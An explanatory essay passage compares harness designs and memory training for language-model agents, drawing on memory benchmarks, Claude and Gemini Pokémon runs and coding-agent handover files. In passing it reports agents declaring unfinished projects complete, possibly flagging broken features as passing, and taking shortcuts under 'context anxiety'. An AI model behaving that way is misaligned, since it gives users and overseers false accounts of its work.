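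Zhang and colleagues treated this as a design fault, though someone who favours memory training could call it a lack of competence, since the model had good notes and discarded them. Their system, ACE, stores notes as a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled. The model reflects on each task afterwards and proposes a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole list.

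They tested this on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email, using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores average two measures of success on the normal test set:

| Notes | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| ACE, rewriting all the notes each time | 56.9 |
| ACE, changing separate entries | 70.3 |

The model was the same in every row, so most of the 17-point gain came from how the harness updated the notes. This is some of the best evidence for the view that design matters more than training, because the model's apparent poor judgement largely disappeared once it no longer had to rewrite the notes completely.

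ACE does need reliable feedback. The model gets it in AppWorld, where it can see whether its code ran, but not in FiNER, where it labels terms in financial documents and can't see whether a label was right. When ACE updated its notes during the FiNER test without access to the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Memory training also needs a reliable score, but only during training. A model that has already learned to take good notes might not need feedback on each new task.

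*ReasoningBank* leaves the model even fewer memory decisions. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had the model judge whether it had succeeded at a task and then write up to three short lessons, from failures as well as successes. Code appends the lessons to a store and, when a new task arrives, finds the most similar earlier task and puts its lessons in the prompt. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 54.0% to 57.4%.

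The model judged its own success correctly only 72.7% of the time on WebArena's shopping tasks, but simulating accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results. Having more notes in the prompt was a bigger problem. On the same tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, and 44.4% with lessons from four.

The harnesses in these systems all put notes in the prompt automatically, so the model doesn't have to decide to search for a note when nothing in view suggests that one exists, which is one of the harder decisions in the Crafter example. The systems also store lessons that apply to many tasks, such as a program that solves the Game of 24 and can be reused on the next puzzle. In a single long task, a note such as the location of an iron deposit may be useful only once, 750 steps later. Good results from these systems therefore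 don't show whether an instructed model can keep track of such a task.

### A second model that sends reminders

A memory agent from Meta addresses that problem more directly. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from AutoMem's, observe that an agent can ignore information that is still in its context window. For example, it may note a requirement, then break it while fixing an unrelated bug, or it may retry a command that failed twenty steps earlier. They call this "behavioral state decay". A longer window doesn't fix it, and neither does a search tool that the agent never uses.

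Their remedy leaves the working agent alone and adds a second model, the memory agent, which runs at every step. The memory agent sees the task description $x$, the last eight messages $w_t$ and a memory bank $B_{t-1}$. It edits the bank, then decides what to send:

$$B_t \sim \pi_M^{\text{edit}}(\,\cdot \mid x, w_t, B_{t-1}), \qquad i_t \sim \pi_M^{\text{intervene}}(\,\cdot \mid x, w_t, B_t)$$

The output $i_t$ is either nothing or a short reminder that goes into the working agent's next prompt. The bank has three parts. One holds stable facts such as requirements and file paths, and another holds attempts and their outcomes. The third, which the working agent never sees, summarizes progress and open risks. The memory agent can change the bank only by saving a fact, saving an attempt, updating the summary or deleting an entry.

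In one customer-service task, a user claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the booking system listed him as a regular member. Working alone, the agent granted compensation based on his claim. When the memory agent was running, the memory agent reminded it to rely on the verified record.

The memory agent in the main experiments was Claude Opus 4.6, working from a prompt. On 85 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 37.6% to 45.9%, or from 32 tasks to 39. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the rate rose from 43.5% to 45.9%, or by two tasks. On τ²-Bench, a set of 278 simulated customer-service conversations, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 55.0% to 61.8% and Opus 4.6's from 66.2% to 68.7%.

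Sonnet 4.5's gain may not come only from being reminded of forgotten facts, because its memory agent, Opus 4.6, is a stronger model and its reminders may also contain better diagnoses. Testing Sonnet 4.5 with a Sonnet 4.5 memory agent would separate the two effects, but the comparisons with Claude models don't include that pairing. Using Opus 4.6 as its own memory agent avoids this problem, but the gains there are small enough that they could be due to chance.

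Wu and colleagues at Meta also removed parts of the system, with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent on τ²-Bench:

| Version | Tasks solved (%) | Average of the three domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Full system | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Whole bank in the prompt at every step | 58.6 | 61.5 |
| A reminder at every step, with no option of silence | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| Reminders from a memory agent with no bank | 60.8 | 61.0 |
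| Mem0, which retrieves the ten best-matching entries | 60.8 | 62.1 |

The researchers emphasise the right-hand column, which gives the airline, retail and telecom domains equal weight, and conclude that a maintained bank with selective reminders works best. The left-hand column gives that conclusion less support. Without a bank, the second model saw only the task and the last eight messages, yet the pair solved just one task fewer than the full system, 169 against 170. Most of the benefit on this benchmark may therefore have come from having a strong model monitor the agent. The bank seemed to help with airline tasks, where the full system scored 78% and the version without a bank 62%, but on telecom tasks the version without a bank was ahead by almost nine points. No such comparison exists for Terminal-Bench, so it's unclear how much of the seven-task gain there came from memory.

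The result still matters for the question of training because, unlike the harnesses that insert notes automatically, this one left the writing, deleting and timing of reminders to a model. Opus 4.6 did all of this from a prompt and, on average, did no harm.

A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse as the memory agent. It was paired with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the working agent on a set of terminal tasks called SETA. The average reward was 0.709 with no memory agent and 0.693 with the untrained one. Training the memory agent on examples from a prompted memory agent raised the reward to 0.720, and RL then raised it to 0.734. On Terminal-Bench, the trained memory agent raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* concludes that smaller open models need training to manage memory well. That may be right, but with the untrained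 memory agent, the number of solved tasks fell only from 56 to 54, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

Qwen3.5-27B also wrote the summaries that helped GLM-4.7-Flash in the CompactionRL study. Yet as a memory agent, it gave slightly worse results than using no memory agent. One explanation is that a capable model can easily write notes but has trouble judging when a note should interrupt the work. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and had Qwen3.5-27B assist different models.

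### Learning when to use memory while the model stays fixed

If timing is the hard part, a developer can train a component other than the language model to handle it. MEMCON, the system in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), places a small lookup table between an agent and its memory store. At each decision point, code reduces the situation to a few features, such as the type of goal, whether the agent has just repeated an action, and how full the store is. The table then selects an operation: retrieve a little or a lot, insert a plan that worked on a similar task, search again with a different query, merge or prune entries, or do nothing.

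The table holds a value $Q(\phi, a)$ for each combination of features $\phi$ and operation $a$. The controller chooses the operation with the highest

$$Q(\phi, a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\phi)}{N_a(\phi)}}$$

where $N(\phi)$ counts earlier decisions in that situation and $N_a(\phi)$ counts how many of them chose $a$. The second term favours operations the controller has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. When a task ends with reward $r$, which is higher for success and for finishing quickly, the controller updates the value of each of the $n$ operations it used. For the operation at position $j$, counting from zero,

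$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\left[\gamma^{\,n-j-1}\, r - Q\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the value moves, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives earlier operations less credit. All of this happens while the agent is in use, and choosing an operation takes no extra call to the language model.

In one of three agent frameworks, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 35.4% success over six benchmarks without memory, 39.0% with an existing memory store called G-Memory, and 42.6% when MEMCON controlled the same store. Across the three frameworks, MEMCON improved on G-Memory by 2.6 to 4.2 points and used 10.9% to 24.1% fewer input tokens. Another memory design, adapted from ChatDev, lowered the average to 31.8%. The model was the same throughout, so the spread of almost 11 points between memory designs supports the claim that design is often at fault.

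The controller's learning has limits, which Jiang and colleagues mostly acknowledge. On the three question-answering benchmarks, the features that describe progress through a task never changed, so the gains there can't come from adapting to progress. Merging or pruning entries may help several tasks later, but the controller receives no credit for that. Within a task, the discount reduces the credit for early decisions. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a decision at step 50 would get about 0.05% of the reward for a win at step 800, so the controller could hardly learn that the decision had been a good one.

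*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to writing. It starts with four written instructions for taking notes, which cover inserting, updating, deleting and skipping. For each stretch of text, a small neural network trained by RL chooses which instructions to give a fixed language model. Another fixed model periodically reviews the worst failures and rewrites the instructions or adds new ones. This automates a developer's work of reading logs and patching prompts, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for AutoMem's harness.

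Both systems learn from whether the notes helped, as memory training does, but they store what they learn in the table or the instructions and leave the language model unchanged. They are evidence that the weights don't need to change, but not that instructions written once are enough.

### Weak models and strong ones

If reliable memory use is a by-product of general ability, stronger models should gain more from the same harness. The table shows accuracy or success rates with and without memory. The FiNER scores are for ACE with correct answers available during practice, the shopping scores for *ReasoningBank* on part of WebArena, and the Terminal-Bench scores for Meta's memory agent.

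| Benchmark | Model | Without memory (%) | With memory (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 64.9 | 2.4 |
| FiNER | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 73.8 | 7.2 |
| FiNER | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 7.6 |
| FiNER | GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 7.5 |
| Shopping | Gemma-3-12B | 17.1 | 24.1 | 7.0 |
| Shopping | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.5 | 44.9 | 6.4 |
| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 49.7 | 10.7 |
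| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 51.9 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 | 2.4 |

On FiNER, the weakest model gained the least, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to weaker models writing noisier lessons. This pattern did not appear on the shopping tasks, where the small Gemma model benefited from its notes about as much as far larger models did. On Terminal-Bench, the weaker model gained more.

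How much a weak model gains from notes seems to depend on how good their writer has to be. Each model in the ACE tests wrote its own lessons, so a weak model had to work from weak lessons. In Meta's system, Opus 4.6 wrote the notes for both agents, and the weaker agent had more to gain from them. *ReasoningBank* also relies on the model's own lessons, but the model writes only a few short ones and never revises or deletes any, which may be why even a 12-billion-parameter model could cope.

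But good notes don't fully make up for a weak model. Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results when they gave smaller models notes written by larger ones. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), in which a model also improves the instructions for writing notes, still reports a loss of performance when notes pass from a strong model to a weak one, though the loss is 4–7% smaller than with earlier methods.

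*Dynamic Cheatsheet* reports some results that count against the view that general ability is enough. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 16.7% to 13.3% on the 2024 AIME questions with the version that looks up earlier questions, as one might expect of a small model. But DeepSeek R1 and o1, which were among the best models at mathematics when the study came out, also showed little or no consistent gain. Suzgun and colleagues found the two models' solutions far too long to make useful notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 12% to 14% on the Game of 24. Its instructions, like GPT-4o's, covered writing and running Python, but it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a program. At least in models of that generation, being good at a task evidently did not guarantee being good at leaving useful notes about it.

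### Models that may already have had the training

All of these studies call a model untrained if the experimenters didn't train it, which leaves open whether its developer trained it to manage memory. OpenAI's training on summarised conversations is one known case of memory training. Anthropic sells a memory tool, so it has an obvious motive to train Claude to use it well, but this is an inference and Anthropic isn't known to have confirmed it. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 are no easier to judge, because published weights don't show which tasks the developer rewarded.

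Developers could train memory skills unintentionally. They commonly use RL to train coding agents with command-line access, which lets the agents write files. If some rollouts succeed because the model wrote down a plan and read it later, the final reward reinforces the note-taking along with the model's other actions. The developer might then say, sincerely but mistakenly, that it had never trained the model to keep notes.

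Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of updating notes with the same DeepSeek model. Any hidden training was present in both versions, so it can't explain the 13-point difference between them, and the conclusion that separate entries work better than complete rewrites still holds. But the comparison doesn't show how either version would perform with a model that never had such training. The better harness might help that model just as much, or it might help only a model that is already good at selecting what to write down.

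Opus 4.6 should also do well as a memory agent whether its note-taking comes from general ability or from training at Anthropic, so its success gives little reason to prefer either explanation. Strong models did better than weak ones in some of these tests, but that doesn't help decide between the explanations, because the strongest models also tend to come from the developers with the most reason to train for long tasks.

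A company building an agent can buy a model that follows memory instructions, and it matters little to the company where that ability came from. But someone deciding whether to withhold memory training needs to know how well a model would manage memory without it, and they can't learn that by testing a model that may have had the training.

Older models are somewhat more informative. GPT-4o learned to save and reuse a program, although it was released in 2024, before most of the published work on training language models to manage memory. Undisclosed memory training is therefore a less likely explanation for its success, though still possible. The achievement was also modest, because one good note worked for every remaining puzzle and the harness included it in the model's prompt each time.

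Failures at note-taking are easier to interpret than successes, which could come from undisclosed training in that skill. If a recent model keeps poor notes despite clear instructions and a sound harness, that is evidence against the claim that general ability is enough. Long games are a good place to look for such failures because an agent has to keep many unrelated facts for thousands of steps and decide for itself when to look them up.

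## Evidence from agents that play long games

In the children's game Pokémon Red, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, and earns eight badges by beating gym leaders. A keen player needs about 26 hours to finish it. Language model agents have taken tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than a context window can hold, so they depend on notes and summaries. David Hershey of Anthropic began livestreaming Claude's attempts in early 2025 under the name Claude Plays Pokémon. The agent had external memory from the start, and successive Claude models have played the game with it.

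### The knowledge base and the critic

The agent's first external memory was a "knowledge base", a text with sections for current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model on the stream, could add, edit or delete text in it with a single tool. The harness put the whole knowledge base into the prompt at every step, so the model never had to search for a note. The harness also supplied a screenshot and a list of facts read from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates, money and items and the team's health.

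When the conversation passed a set number of turns, the harness had Claude write a summary, cleared the conversation and started a new one from the summary. A second copy of Claude, the critic, then checked the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent its comments to the first copy.

This design's sections for current status and inventory probably encouraged poor notes, because they prompted Claude to copy facts that the harness already displayed at every step. In one entry, Claude recorded its coordinates, its money and the health of three creatures. It also wrote that it was in front of a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, but the building was an ordinary house.

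### How Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes failed

Anthropic's chart showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet earning three Pokémon badges in about 35,000 steps. Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) describes what viewers of the stream saw as Claude made this kind of progress, and some viewers added details in the comments.

A viewer called MrCheeze reported that Claude could write that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern wall, then search that wall again the next time it saw it. He attributed this to Claude's lack of impatience. He also noticed that Claude was drawn to places that came up often in its notes. On one floor, it reached a ladder it had rarely seen, then ran back to check whether a ladder it had seen hundreds of times led anywhere. An explorer should instead favor places that rarely appear in its notes, because frequent mentions usually mean the agent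 has already spent a lot of time there.

The first run was, in MrCheeze's words, "mercy killed" when the knowledge base had filled almost entirely with false claims about Claude's progress and how to get further. By then, Claude had become fixated on the southern wall of Cerulean City.

After the second run, Hershey gave Claude separate short-term and long-term files, which it could edit and archive. Viewers thought this improved its navigation. But in the third run, after losing a battle and waking up at an earlier Pokémon Center, Claude decided it had already crossed Mt. Moon, and it deleted all its notes on the route through the mountain.

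In the same run, Claude correctly identified Route 4 as the way to Cerulean City. But the caves of Mt. Moon split Route 4 in two, and Claude wrongly concluded that it could reach the city from the near half without crossing the mountain. Whenever it wandered into the caves and made progress, it deliberately lost a battle so that the game would send it back outside. Claude got through Mt. Moon after about 69 hours, when the critic detected that it was going in circles.

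These failures are evidence against the view that storage, instructions and a reasonable harness are enough, at least for a model of that generation. Claude disregarded its notes even when they were put in the prompt automatically, a method that worked well in *ReasoningBank* and *Dynamic Cheatsheet*. Misreading the screen explains some of the failures, since a model that mistakes a house for a Pokémon Center will write a false note however good its judgement about notes. It doesn't explain why Claude repeatedly searched a wall that it had already ruled out in its notes.

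Better storage alone helped only a little in *Research Notes* (2025), a separate project that ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the same game. Its developer let the models attach permanent labels to map coordinates, and the harness displayed the labels as text and on the screenshot. The model no longer forgot that it had seen the Pokémon Center, but the developer called the benefits "immediate but marginal".

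### From Opus 4.5 to a finished game

The next four Claude models on the stream got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they reached the same obstacles faster. Opus 4.5 was the first to get past them, in late 2025. It had better vision, and its note-taking had also changed. Earlier models wrote a lot of notes but seldom seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 routinely followed its own written directions, so it could usually return to a place once it had recorded the route.

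*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), which Bradshaw edited and a friend of his mostly wrote, follows Opus 4.5 and its two successors to the end of the game. Opus 4.5's notes worked best in the Safari Zone, a large park that viewers had expected to stop it. It searched the area systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps. It left behind an item it later needed, but used its notes to return to the spot quickly.

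In other places, good notes were not enough. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in an office building because it mistook the key it needed for a worthless object or a bystander. It needed 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. It couldn't work out which switch did what, and it kept writing its mistaken conclusions into its notes, where they misled it again.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 had taken roughly 200,000 to get through the mansion. Both models then failed at the same puzzles, which require pushing boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 apparently could, according to one commenter, but usually dismissed them as decoration. It once noted what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory.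 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model, had made a similar mistake a year earlier when it deleted its notes on Mt. Moon.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, the first Claude model to do so. Bradshaw and his friend credit the last step mostly to vision, since Opus 4.7 could see the switches without help. Memory also helped. One viewer saw the model write down its solutions to the boulder puzzles and use them to re-solve each puzzle several times.

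Hershey had also changed the harness to let Opus 4.7 zoom in on parts of the screen and save screenshots for later. The screenshots are a form of external memory that can keep details the model failed to put into words. In Cerulean City, for example, Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because it mistook the building for a shop, and it later used a saved screenshot to correct itself. Neither the zoom nor the screenshots seem to have decided the outcome. Another change let the model press more buttons in one step, which makes its step counts hard to compare with those of Opus 4.6.

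Other changes removed the critic, much of the general advice in the prompt, and some limits on memory files that were meant to prevent mistakes. Opus 4.7 therefore had less supervision than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but managed its notes better, which is reasonable evidence that the model itself had improved at handling memory.

### Gemini and a harness that kept the map

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, a year earlier. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built the agent, Gemini Plays Pokémon. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) reports that, when asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion".

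The harness supported Gemini in several ways, according to Google's description, which *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the recent history with a summary and kept the earlier summaries in the context. Gemini tracked three ranked goals, along with contingency plans and lists of things to explore. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and pointed out errors. Two more instances had special prompts, one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles.

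The harness also gave Gemini a text map of its surroundings. Gemini therefore didn't need to keep notes on where things were and where it had already been, which were the notes Claude kept getting wrong. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions a test in which Joel Z removed all images from the model's context for part of the game. Gemini did roughly as well without them.

The path-finding tool reduced the demands on memory further. It could take the character across a whole map, as long as Gemini had already explored the way, whereas Claude's navigator could only reach points visible on the screen. One commenter on Bradshaw's post argued that this also kept Gemini's plans coherent, because an agent that spends a long time in a maze forgets why it went there. Joel Z added the tool mid-run, in April 2025, and Gemini then solved a maze it had previously failed to solve. He said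 that his stream was not evidence that Gemini was the better model.

Gemini's context window could hold a million tokens, but when the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This resembles Claude's tendency to return to familiar places. Google described the observation as anecdotal, but if it holds generally, keeping the entire history in context can impair an agent's planning.

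By about March 2026, a Gemini model had finished Pokémon Blue without the prepared map or the two special-purpose instances used in the first run, though it could write its own path-finding programs in Python. The first run shows that a harness can make up for poor memory management when the developer understands the game's structure. The later run suggests that stronger models need less of that help.

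### 413 files and ten files

Anthropic has published two comparisons of models playing Pokémon with a folder they could write to freely. The first appeared in *Agent Harness Design* in April 2026, and the second in *The components of agent memory* on 6 November 2026. Several news sites reported the second article's figures, including Qubit in Hungarian (*Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket*, 2026) and РБК-Україна in Ukrainian (*Claude навчився "спати", як людина*, 2026).

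| Comparison | Model | Steps | Files | Characters of notes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14,000 | 31 | – | still in the second town |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14,000 | 10 | – | three badges |
| November | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 10,000 | 413 | about 978,000 | one badge |
| November | Claude Fable 5 | about 10,000 | 10 | about 43,400 | four badges |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet recorded almost everything. It often created a new file for a single battle, item or character, and spread its 413 files over 225 folders. The game state kept changing, so the notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time rearranging them. At one point it spent 17 steps in a row only creating and deleting files.

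Fable 5, released in June 2026, kept its ten files in three folders. It wrote down strategies it had tried, rules it had worked out and its current goals. According to Qubit, Anthropic attributes the model's advantage to recording only what the game would not show it. Fable 5 could read its money and position off the screen at any time, but it would have lost a tested strategy if it hadn't written it down. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* (2026) reports that Anthropic's article describes memory as a kind of prediction. An agent that records a rule predicts that it will need the rule again.

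At four characters to a token, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes came to about 245,000 tokens, so it could not have read them all at once in its 200,000-token context window. Fable 5's notes came to about 11,000 tokens, so it could have reread the whole folder at any time.

When both models had a plain folder for notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes grew by about 98 characters per step and Fable 5's by about 4. A better harness had much the same effect on the notes of *AutoMem*'s NetHack agent. A developer can apparently get compact notes by changing either the model or the harness.

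An agent can keep few files and still take poor notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 31 files and made little progress, because it used them to copy down what characters in the game said. Two of the files recorded almost the same facts about two caterpillar-like creatures. Opus 4.6, by contrast, kept a file of lessons from its own failures, including how to beat a particular opponent before the opponent could put the team to sleep.

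One entry in that file records that a certain wall was solid along its whole length, with the coordinates and step number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written a similar note about its eastern wall. Counting files or reading samples of notes can't show whether a model will act on what it wrote, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed to do so.

### A building on the wrong side of the mountain

Anthropic's November article also follows a single bad note. The entrance to Mt. Moon is on the west side of the map and the exit is on the east. A Pokémon Center stands near the entrance. The character can jump down a nearby ledge but not climb it, and jumping leads back to the road to the mountain.

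Claude used the Pokémon Center as a landmark but recorded it as on the east side. Each time it left the building, it concluded that it was past the caves. It went over the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City.

The researchers then started from the same folder of notes and had Claude review it before continuing the game. Anthropic calls this kind of review between sessions "dreaming". Claude compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected the entry. According to Qubit, Claude then went straight back into the caves and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

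This comparison is better controlled than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, because both attempts began with the same notes. Eric Thomas (2026) points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that the review also involved no training. The result supports the view that a good harness can repair bad memory. Claude could find its mistake once the harness gave it the log and a chance to check, but it did not check the note during play, even after jumping off the same ledge three times. A model better at managing its memory might have done so. However, this is a single pair of attempts that Anthropic chose to publish.

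The repair also depended on a second kind of storage, a log of what had actually happened, which made it possible to check the note. An agent with only its own notes can become trapped by a false one, as happened to a small model in a project described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* (2026). The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on this over what was on the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the developer abandoned the run. He then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses that need testing. Fable 5 later played well in the same harness, but it had that instruction from the start, so we can't tell from its run whether it would have tested such a note without being told to.

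### Memorised walkthroughs and single runs

Every model in these runs was trained on text about Pokémon before it played. Bradshaw and his friend say that Claude and Gemini both routinely draw on the many walkthroughs online. Gemini got much further in its first run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, partly because it recalled that the way to leave Cerulean City is to cut down a tree on the east side. Later Claude models recalled this too.

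That makes short notes harder to interpret. A model that remembers the plot from training doesn't need to write it down, so some of what looks like good selection may be better recall. The replication gave Fable 5 only screenshots and its own notes in Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, and told it not to rely on remembered facts about the game. Fable 5 still used what it remembered, writing down an errand, including whom to see and what to collect, 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel. A sequel, *The Brave Wanderer* (2026), attributes half of the model's fluency in FireRed to memorised walkthroughs, though this is a rough judgement rather than a measurement.

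Memorisation can't account for everything, because no walkthrough lists the doors that this agent has already tried. Claude also put the Pokémon Center on the wrong side of Mt. Moon, although any guide to the game gives its position.

The small number of runs is a bigger weakness. Thomas notes that Anthropic's November comparison rests on one game per model, and luck matters a lot in Pokémon. The same Claude model's time to get out of Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. Opus 4.7 may have benefited from throwing away an item that had let earlier models escape from caves and lose their progress. Bradshaw estimated in 2025 that a rigorous test would need at least ten complete playthroughs and perhaps a year.

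More runs would make the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 more certain, but they wouldn't explain it. The models came out about 16 months apart, and Fable 5 is also better at vision, planning and reasoning. Better notes may have helped it win badges, but better play may also have improved its notes, since a model that gets lost less often has less confusion to record. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 to manage memory, but it hasn't said so.

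The runs do show that a folder alone is not enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all the storage it could use, and much of what it stored was useless or harmful. To judge which restriction would limit a model more, it would also help to see Fable 5 play without a folder. If it still did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with one, that would suggest that general ability matters more in this game than stored notes.

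Anthropic could also swap the two models' folders. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued from Fable 5's ten files, its progress would show how much good notes help a model that doesn't write them itself. Fable 5, given Sonnet's 413 files, would either clean them up or struggle to find what it needs. Neither swap would show whether memory training caused the difference between the models.

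## Evidence from coding agents that keep project notes

Coding agents often work on projects that take many sessions. One advantage they have over game-playing agents is that the project itself is a record of their work. The code an agent wrote yesterday is still on disk, and the agent can run it to see whether it works. The agent's notes only have to hold what it can't recover from the project, such as the user's original request or which approaches have failed.

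### The notes a coding agent uses

An instruction file is a text file that the harness loads at the start of a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses one named CLAUDE.md, and many other agents use AGENTS.md. The file typically explains the project's layout, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Developers write some of these files and have an agent generate others. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects with an instruction file.

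Agents also write progress files, such as NOTES.md, for their own later use. Many keep a to-do list and tick off items as they work.

The version history is the most reliable of these records. Most projects use Git, a program that lets a programmer or an agent save snapshots of the code, called commits, each with a short message describing the change. Even if the message is wrong, the snapshots show exactly what changed, so an agent can check a doubtful note against them. Claude similarly used the log of its Pokémon session to correct its notes.

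Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md into the context window automatically, while the model searches for most other files when it needs them. After a compaction, Claude Code continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

### A handover between two sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares agents on a long project to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic found that compaction alone did not solve this problem, even for Opus 4.5, its best coding model at the time. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a digest of the article, describes two ways agents failed. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the work half done. In other cases, an agent in a later session saw how much already existed and declared the project finished.

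Anthropic's harness begins with an initializer agent, which runs once to prepare the project. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a talk by Anthropic staff, gives a copy of the chat program Slack as an example request. The initializer turns the request into a list of features, which can have more than 200 entries. Each feature has a flag for whether it passes its tests. The initializer also creates a progress file, a Git repository and a script that starts the program.

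Suppose an agent begins its twelfth session on a project with an empty context window. As instructed, it reads the progress file and the recent commits, which show that the previous session finished the feature for deleting messages. It then chooses message editing, which is still marked "false" in the feature list. It writes the code, checks that the feature works, commits the change, marks the feature "true" and updates the progress file, so that the thirteenth session can start from those records.

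This harness makes several memory decisions for the model. The agent doesn't have to work out which tasks remain, because the initializer listed them all at the start, and it doesn't have to decide when to consult its notes. Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file. But the agent still has to set the flags correctly. If it marks a broken feature as working, later sessions will probably skip it.

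Anthropic removed some of these supports as its models improved. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early when its context window seemed nearly full, a behavior called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, so the harness cleared the window completely between sessions and used files to hand over the work. This behavior was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so Anthropic could run it in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer in charge also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages. An earlier attempt to cut most of the harness at once had produced worse results, so the engineer removed one part at a time. The engineer kept a planning agent that wrote a full specification, because the coding agent built a less complete program without it.

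The newer models evidently needed less help to stay on course. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether this came from general ability or from training on long tasks.

### Notes that nobody asked for

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes without being prompted, in files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md. It wrote them both for the user and for its own later reference, and more often as its context window filled up.

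Cognition considered removing some of Devin's own memory management and letting the model take over, but performance fell when it relied on the model's notes alone. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. In Cognition's words, "the model didn't know what it didn't know". The model also sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Explicitly telling the agent to use its earlier notes helped in certain cases but worked less well than Devin's existing memory system.

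Cognition thought better prompts would very likely improve the notes, so these failures don't show that prompting was bound to fall short. They also don't show how an untrained model behaves, because Anthropic may have trained Sonnet 4.5 to store information in files. Cognition, an outsider, guessed this from the model's behaviour and suspected that the RL training had not yet made the habit reliable. If Cognition is right, training can produce a habit of writing notes before it produces good notes.

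Cognition also ran into "context anxiety" with Sonnet 4.5. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it took shortcuts when its estimate ran low. Reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt helped. So did enabling a million-token window but capping the agent's use at 200,000, which kept the model from estimating that it was near the limit.

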